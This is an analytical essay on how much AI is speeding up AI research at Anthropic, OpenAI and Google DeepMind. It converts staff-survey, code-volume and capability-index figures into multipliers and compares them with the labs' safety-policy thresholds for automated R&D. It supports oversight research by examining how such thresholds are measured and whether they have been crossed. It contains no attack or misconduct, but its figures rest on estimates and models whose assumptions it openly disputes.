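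### Which quantity does a source mean?

A few questions usually settle it:

- What gets faster? If the answer is coding or some other task, the number is narrower than M_L. If it is everything the staff do, the number is M_L.
- Does the number already allow for waiting on experiments? M_A does. M_L doesn't, so it needs a conversion before it says anything about algorithms.
- Do bigger training runs count as progress? If so, the number is M_P, and the next thing to find out is whether training compute is still growing in the scenario. If not, it is probably M_A.
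- Does AI make the staff faster, or is it like having more of them? Extra staff count for less than extra speed.
- What is the comparison? "Three times faster than in 2024" includes every cause of faster progress. "Three times faster than without AI" includes only AI's help, and depends on which AI tools, how many staff and how much compute the other world has.
- Is it a pace or an amount? Improving algorithms 10 times faster is very different from making them 10 times as efficient.
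- Has someone already converted the number? A survey answer may or may not include an allowance for limited compute, so it helps to see how respondents reached it.

A reader who can't answer these questions from the source can try each reading and see how much the result changes. For a speedup of 1.2, M_P is 1.05 if the number is M_L and 1.2 if it is M_P, which makes little difference to how much progress to expect over the next year. For a speedup of 5, the same two readings give an M_P of 1.7 and 5, which mean 50-fold and 100,000-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

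## Which multiplier do AI companies' figures and thresholds use?

AI companies publish figures for all three speedups and for other quantities, usually without explaining how to convert one into another. The conversions matter because some companies' safety policies set thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. The most debated figures came from Anthropic in April 2026. Staff estimated that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about 4 times as productive, but Anthropic concluded that the model would not meet the company's threshold of doubling the pace of progress.

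### Fourfold productivity and less than twofold progress

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the survey, in which technical staff compared their productivity using the model with their productivity without AI. Their answers varied widely, and "the geometric mean is on the order of 4×". Anthropic took this figure seriously but estimated that the multiplier on overall progress was below 2, because researchers also need compute to test promising ideas at scale. Doubling overall progress through higher productivity "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40×.

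Anthropic was therefore careful not to treat a productivity figure as a progress figure. But it didn't publish the conversion, and Greenblatt doubts the result. In the Redwood Research post on the fourfold figure, Greenblatt assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress (s = 2/3). With the labor exponent of 0.55, a true labor speedup of 4 makes algorithms improve 2.15 times faster and overall progress 1.75 times faster. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times faster (M_A), which takes a labor speedup of about 5.3 (M_L). On these assumptions, doubling overall progress would take only a third more uplift than Anthropic's staff reported, rather than ten times as much.

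Working backward from Anthropic's claim gives the exponent it implies. If the survey measured M_L, then an M_L of 40 has to produce an M_A of 2.5:

40^a = 2.5, so a = ln 2.5 / ln 40 ≈ 0.25

This is below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt finds plausible. If s were 1/2 instead, the exponent would be 0.30, at the bottom of that range. An exponent of 0.25 would also mean that the fourfold uplift made overall progress only about 1.3 times faster.

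Anthropic may instead have assumed that compute limits how much extra labor can speed up progress. In the CES formula with equal weights, a ρ of about −0.67 also turns an M_L of 40 into an M_A of 2.5. An M_L of 4 would then give an M_P of about 1.5, which is closer to Greenblatt's 1.75. But even unlimited labor would give an M_A of only 2.8 and an M_P of 2.2, so a company that believed this would expect AI labor to only about double its pace of progress, unless AI also improved research taste.

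The simplest explanation is that the survey didn't measure M_L. Anthropic refers to "productivity uplift on individual tasks", which sounds more like how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. Greenblatt estimated M_L at 1.55 at the time, which gives an M_P of about 1.2, and suspected that well-informed Anthropic staff would put M_L closer to 1.5 than to 4. If survey answers are that far above M_L, an answer of 40 might correspond to an M_L of less than 10, and Anthropic's claim would be reasonable. But the claim would be nearly useless to outsiders, who don't know how survey answers relate to any defined quantity. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it.

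Surveys like this have other weaknesses. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Kwa describes a METR study in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

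### A bend in the capability index

Anthropic also measured overall progress without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. It made its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using mostly internal benchmarks, and compared how fast its best models' scores had risen in a recent period and an earlier one. Scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period, depending on where Anthropic divided the two.

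If the index rises in line with the logarithm of effective compute, this ratio measures how much overall progress has accelerated. It doesn't measure M_P, because it includes acceleration from every cause. Epoch AI, for example, linked the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which are a new kind of model rather than a new source of research labor. Anthropic therefore used the ratio only to rule out an acceleration caused by AI. If the index hadn't accelerated, Anthropic could be fairly sure that AI wasn't accelerating progress, but if it had, Anthropic had to find out why.

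Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence against an AI-driven doubling, but it is also the evidence Anthropic was least able to support in public, because the details were sensitive. Staff had made some early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. On closer inspection, the contributions were smaller than claimed, or the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

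Anthropic also argued that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even if AI caused the slope to bend, Mythos Preview itself was not the cause. Greenblatt thinks the opposite inference is right, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one.

### What 8 times as much code implies

Kwa's July 2026 analysis avoids self-reports by starting from an 8-fold rise in the amount of code merged (added to the company's shared code) per person at Anthropic. As earlier sections explained, this gives an M_L of about 2.83 and an M_A of 1.77, almost regardless of how well code substitutes for other work. Kwa shows that this robustness is partly a coincidence, because the results are least sensitive to substitution when output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

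The estimate depends more on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. Kwa discusses several reasons it might not be:

- AI may speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. This alone lowers M_L to between 2.33 and 2.66.
- AI may use more lines for the same function. But output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters. Kwa therefore thinks wordier code explains little of the later rise.
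- Staff may write code that is barely worth having. Kwa suggests a lower limit on its value. If AI makes a job less than 25 times faster, and people still choose to spend their time on it, the resulting code should be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code for each hour it would have taken by hand.
- Writing code with AI may simply be more fun, in which case people could spend more time on it than the research justifies. The 4% limit would then fail too.

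The calculation could also underestimate M_L, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of researchers' work 1.3 times faster, M_L would be 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa concludes that M_L is probably above 2, and the caveats would need to have very large effects to overturn that conclusion. I put more weight on the caveats about value than Kwa does, because nobody outside Anthropic can check what the extra code was for.

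Kwa expects Anthropic to reach its threshold at an M_L of about 3.5, while Greenblatt's figure is 5.3. Both use an exponent of 0.55, but Kwa applies the twofold threshold to algorithmic progress (3.5^0.55 is about 2), while Greenblatt applies it to overall progress. Anthropic's wording helps explain the difference. The system card describes the threshold in one place as "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one", which could easily mean algorithms alone, but elsewhere refers to the pace of AI progress and to "overall progress". Greenblatt's reading fits the document as a whole better.

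| Meaning of "twice as fast" | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| M_A of 2, exponent 0.55 (Kwa) | 3.5 |
| M_P of 2, exponent 0.55, s = 2/3 (Greenblatt) | 5.3 |
| M_P of 2, exponent 0.55, s = 1/2 | 7.4 |
| M_P of 2 in the AI Futures Model, by Greenblatt's account | About 8 |
| M_P of 2, on the scale of Anthropic's survey | About 40 |

At Kwa's 3.5, overall progress would be 1.67 times faster by Greenblatt's formula. An M_L of 2.83 gives an M_P of 1.5. In July, Kwa thought the multiplier could reach 3.5 within about a year, so whether Anthropic was close to its threshold could depend on which of the first two rows applies.

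### From below 2 to about 2

Anthropic later reported speedups closer to the threshold. In August 2026, the company said that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

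According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version and argued that "about two" would have been a more informative description than "below two". This seems right, since the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than the 0.03 difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR regards as an early warning.

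The estimates in Anthropic's system cards also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. Adding more of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. That number comes from a much more thorough investigation by METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing benchmark results for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

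METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The lower ratio could mean that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

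According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the time of the assessment, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. That larger role for other factors fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which human research caused the first bend in the index.

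METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to take the 80% largely on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's conclusion is still better evidence than a staff survey, because people from outside the company examined several kinds of data.

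### What a doubled pace implies about labor

METR's factor of 2 compares Anthropic's current pace of progress with its earlier pace, so it isn't M_P, which compares the current pace with what it would be without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier pace, and M_P is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With s = 2/3, M_A is then 2, and Greenblatt's exponent gives an M_L of 3.5. If AI accounts for all of the increase, M_P is 2 and M_L is 5.3.

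Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a higher number. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted material. Starting from a doubling of overall progress, Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times faster, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. With a labor exponent of 0.5, the labor speedup is the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because several months of faster progress have used up easier improvements, so keeping the same pace takes more research effort.

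Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for the 10 from Cotra's own calculation. I don't think the match adds much, because that calculation could easily have given 4, and when staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring, Greenblatt's estimate of M_L was less than half that.

The reported 12 allows a rough check of Anthropic's April claim. With the implied exponent of 0.25, an M_L of 12 gives an M_P of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 from METR's figures. So METR's finding doesn't refute Anthropic's conversion, provided that the two sets of staff reports measure the same thing and staff don't exaggerate. With Greenblatt's exponent, an M_L of 12 would make overall progress almost 3 times as fast, at the top of METR's range. The April claim may have been a fairly good rule for interpreting Anthropic's surveys, even if 0.25 is the wrong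 exponent for true labor speedups.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. An M_L of 1.55 implies about the same speedup, and METR's central estimate is well above it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that a moderate rise in capability produced a large increase in research labor, and that the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks are wrong. For example, at a ρ of −1.2, the low end of economists' estimates, unlimited labor could make overall progress only about 1.5 times faster at s = 2/3. An M_P of 1.7 would rule out that limit, but 1.3, the low end of METR's range, would not.

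Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that some of the acceleration may have come from progress getting easier, as when companies began to get large gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The more someone doubts that AI caused the acceleration, the more they should conclude that research effort has become more productive. In that case, M_P is closer to 1 but the underlying pace of progress has risen.

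### Reports that seem to disagree

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

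These success rates resemble the task fraction, but they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Suppose that all research consisted of such tasks, that successes took no human time, and that failures added none. By Amdahl's law, a rise from 23% to 46% would raise M_L from at most 1.3 to at most 1.85. With Greenblatt's exponent and s = 2/3, M_P would rise from 1.1 to about 1.27. Doubling the success rate would make overall progress only about 15% faster than before.

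The true effect could be smaller, since people spend time writing instructions, checking results and recovering from failures. It could also be larger, because agents that need some help are still useful. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The tasks with interventions would not count toward the 35%.

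OpenAI's spending figures are even further from measuring a speedup. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices customers pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure the cost of an input, which can quadruple while research speeds up only slightly.

Google DeepMind looked directly at overall progress and found no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organizational investment.

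This is compatible with OpenAI's success rates and with a fairly large labor speedup at Google DeepMind. An M_L of 1.5 would give an M_P of only about 1.17. A 17% change would be very hard to detect, because the index for a single company is based on few models and METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

At the end of November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. AI can be a major factor in gains without making them arrive faster than before. For example, if progress would have slowed to 70% of its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to 100%, AI would be responsible for 30% of the gains and the index would look steady. But Google DeepMind didn't describe its October result this way,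 and it had attributed its one above-trend model to other causes. Kavukcuoglu may have meant newer models, or he may have rated AI's contribution more highly than the October analysis supports.

The gap between the findings for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to explain by a difference in definition, because both findings compare a capability index with its own past. The gap may come from noise or the choice of benchmarks, or AI may speed up one company more than the other. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, is compatible with either explanation.

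METR's update on time horizons, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds a third trend. It found that the length of task that public models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. This trend measures growth in capability from all causes, including bigger training runs, so it is closest to overall progress. Converting it to a multiplier requires a baseline. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as the long-run trend, which doubled every seven months, and 1.1 times as fast as a trend that doubles every four months, the figure that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the original plot.

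The trend also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgment, time horizons could keep doubling quickly while M_L rises much more slowly. METR's doubled pace at Anthropic has the same limitation, since it covers mostly well-specified tasks.

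### What would cross a safety threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the thresholds differ in the amount and kind of speedup. Anthropic revised its wording twice in 2026. Version 3 of its policy, from February, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a clearer definition. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress for reasons related to automated research, for example by doubling the pace of progress.

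Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. In Cotra's summary, the acceleration threshold is now met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition compares progress with its past pace, whereas Anthropic's statement in August compared it with research without AI. The two comparisons can give different results. If progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of its old pace, an M_P of 2 would bring it to only 1.6 times the old pace, below the threshold. If progress without AI would have risen to 120% of its old pace, an M_P of 1.67 would be enough to reach the threshold.

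The second condition prevents compute alone from meeting the threshold, which would be hard anyway. At s = 2/3, doubling overall progress with no AI help would require training compute to grow 4 times as fast as usual on a log scale, which means about 400-fold (4.5^4) a year instead of 4.5-fold.

Compute could more easily make up the last part of a doubling. Suppose that M_A is 2.2 and training compute starts to grow 10-fold a year. Overall progress then runs at about twice its old pace, compared with 1.8 times under ordinary compute growth. AI is clearly the main cause of the speedup but not the only one. As Cotra summarizes the policy, AI has to be "plausibly" the cause, which leaves room for judgment in a case like this.

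Anthropic's actual case may be similar. METR's estimate is about 2, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Cotra thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", while Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra and Anthropic could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the roughly 20% of the increase that didn't come from AI matters.

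The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months.

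| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Could faster compute growth alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall pace, at least 2 times | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | No, AI must plausibly be the cause |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Research labor, one assistant per researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | No, compute isn't labor |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Overall pace, 5 times (or a superhuman research scientist) | Progress in 2024 | No, the model must cause the improvement |
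| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Overall pace, "substantially" faster | Historical rates | No, the acceleration must result from using the AI |

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the overall pace of progress, is much higher than OpenAI's "High" threshold and much lower than its "Critical" one. The "High" threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant. That roughly doubles the number of people, which is equivalent to an M_L of about 1.4 after the usual penalty for parallel work. By Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would be less than 15% faster. The "Critical" threshold is a fivefold overall pace, which requires an M_A of 7 at s = 2/3 and an M_L of about 34.

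OpenAI's "Critical" test measures calendar time between generations of models, which bigger training runs also shorten. The test requires the model to cause the speedup, so a speedup from compute alone wouldn't count, but OpenAI would still have to decide how to treat one that comes only partly from compute. The test's fixed 2024 baseline avoids an argument about which earlier period to use.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) gives no number. A model reaches its acceleration level when a company has used the model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates as a result. The capability index from October can be used to check this directly. If the index stays on its earlier trend, the model hasn't reached the level, even if AI is doing most of the research. A separate level could still apply in that case,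 because it depends on what the model can do and not on how fast progress is. It covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost.
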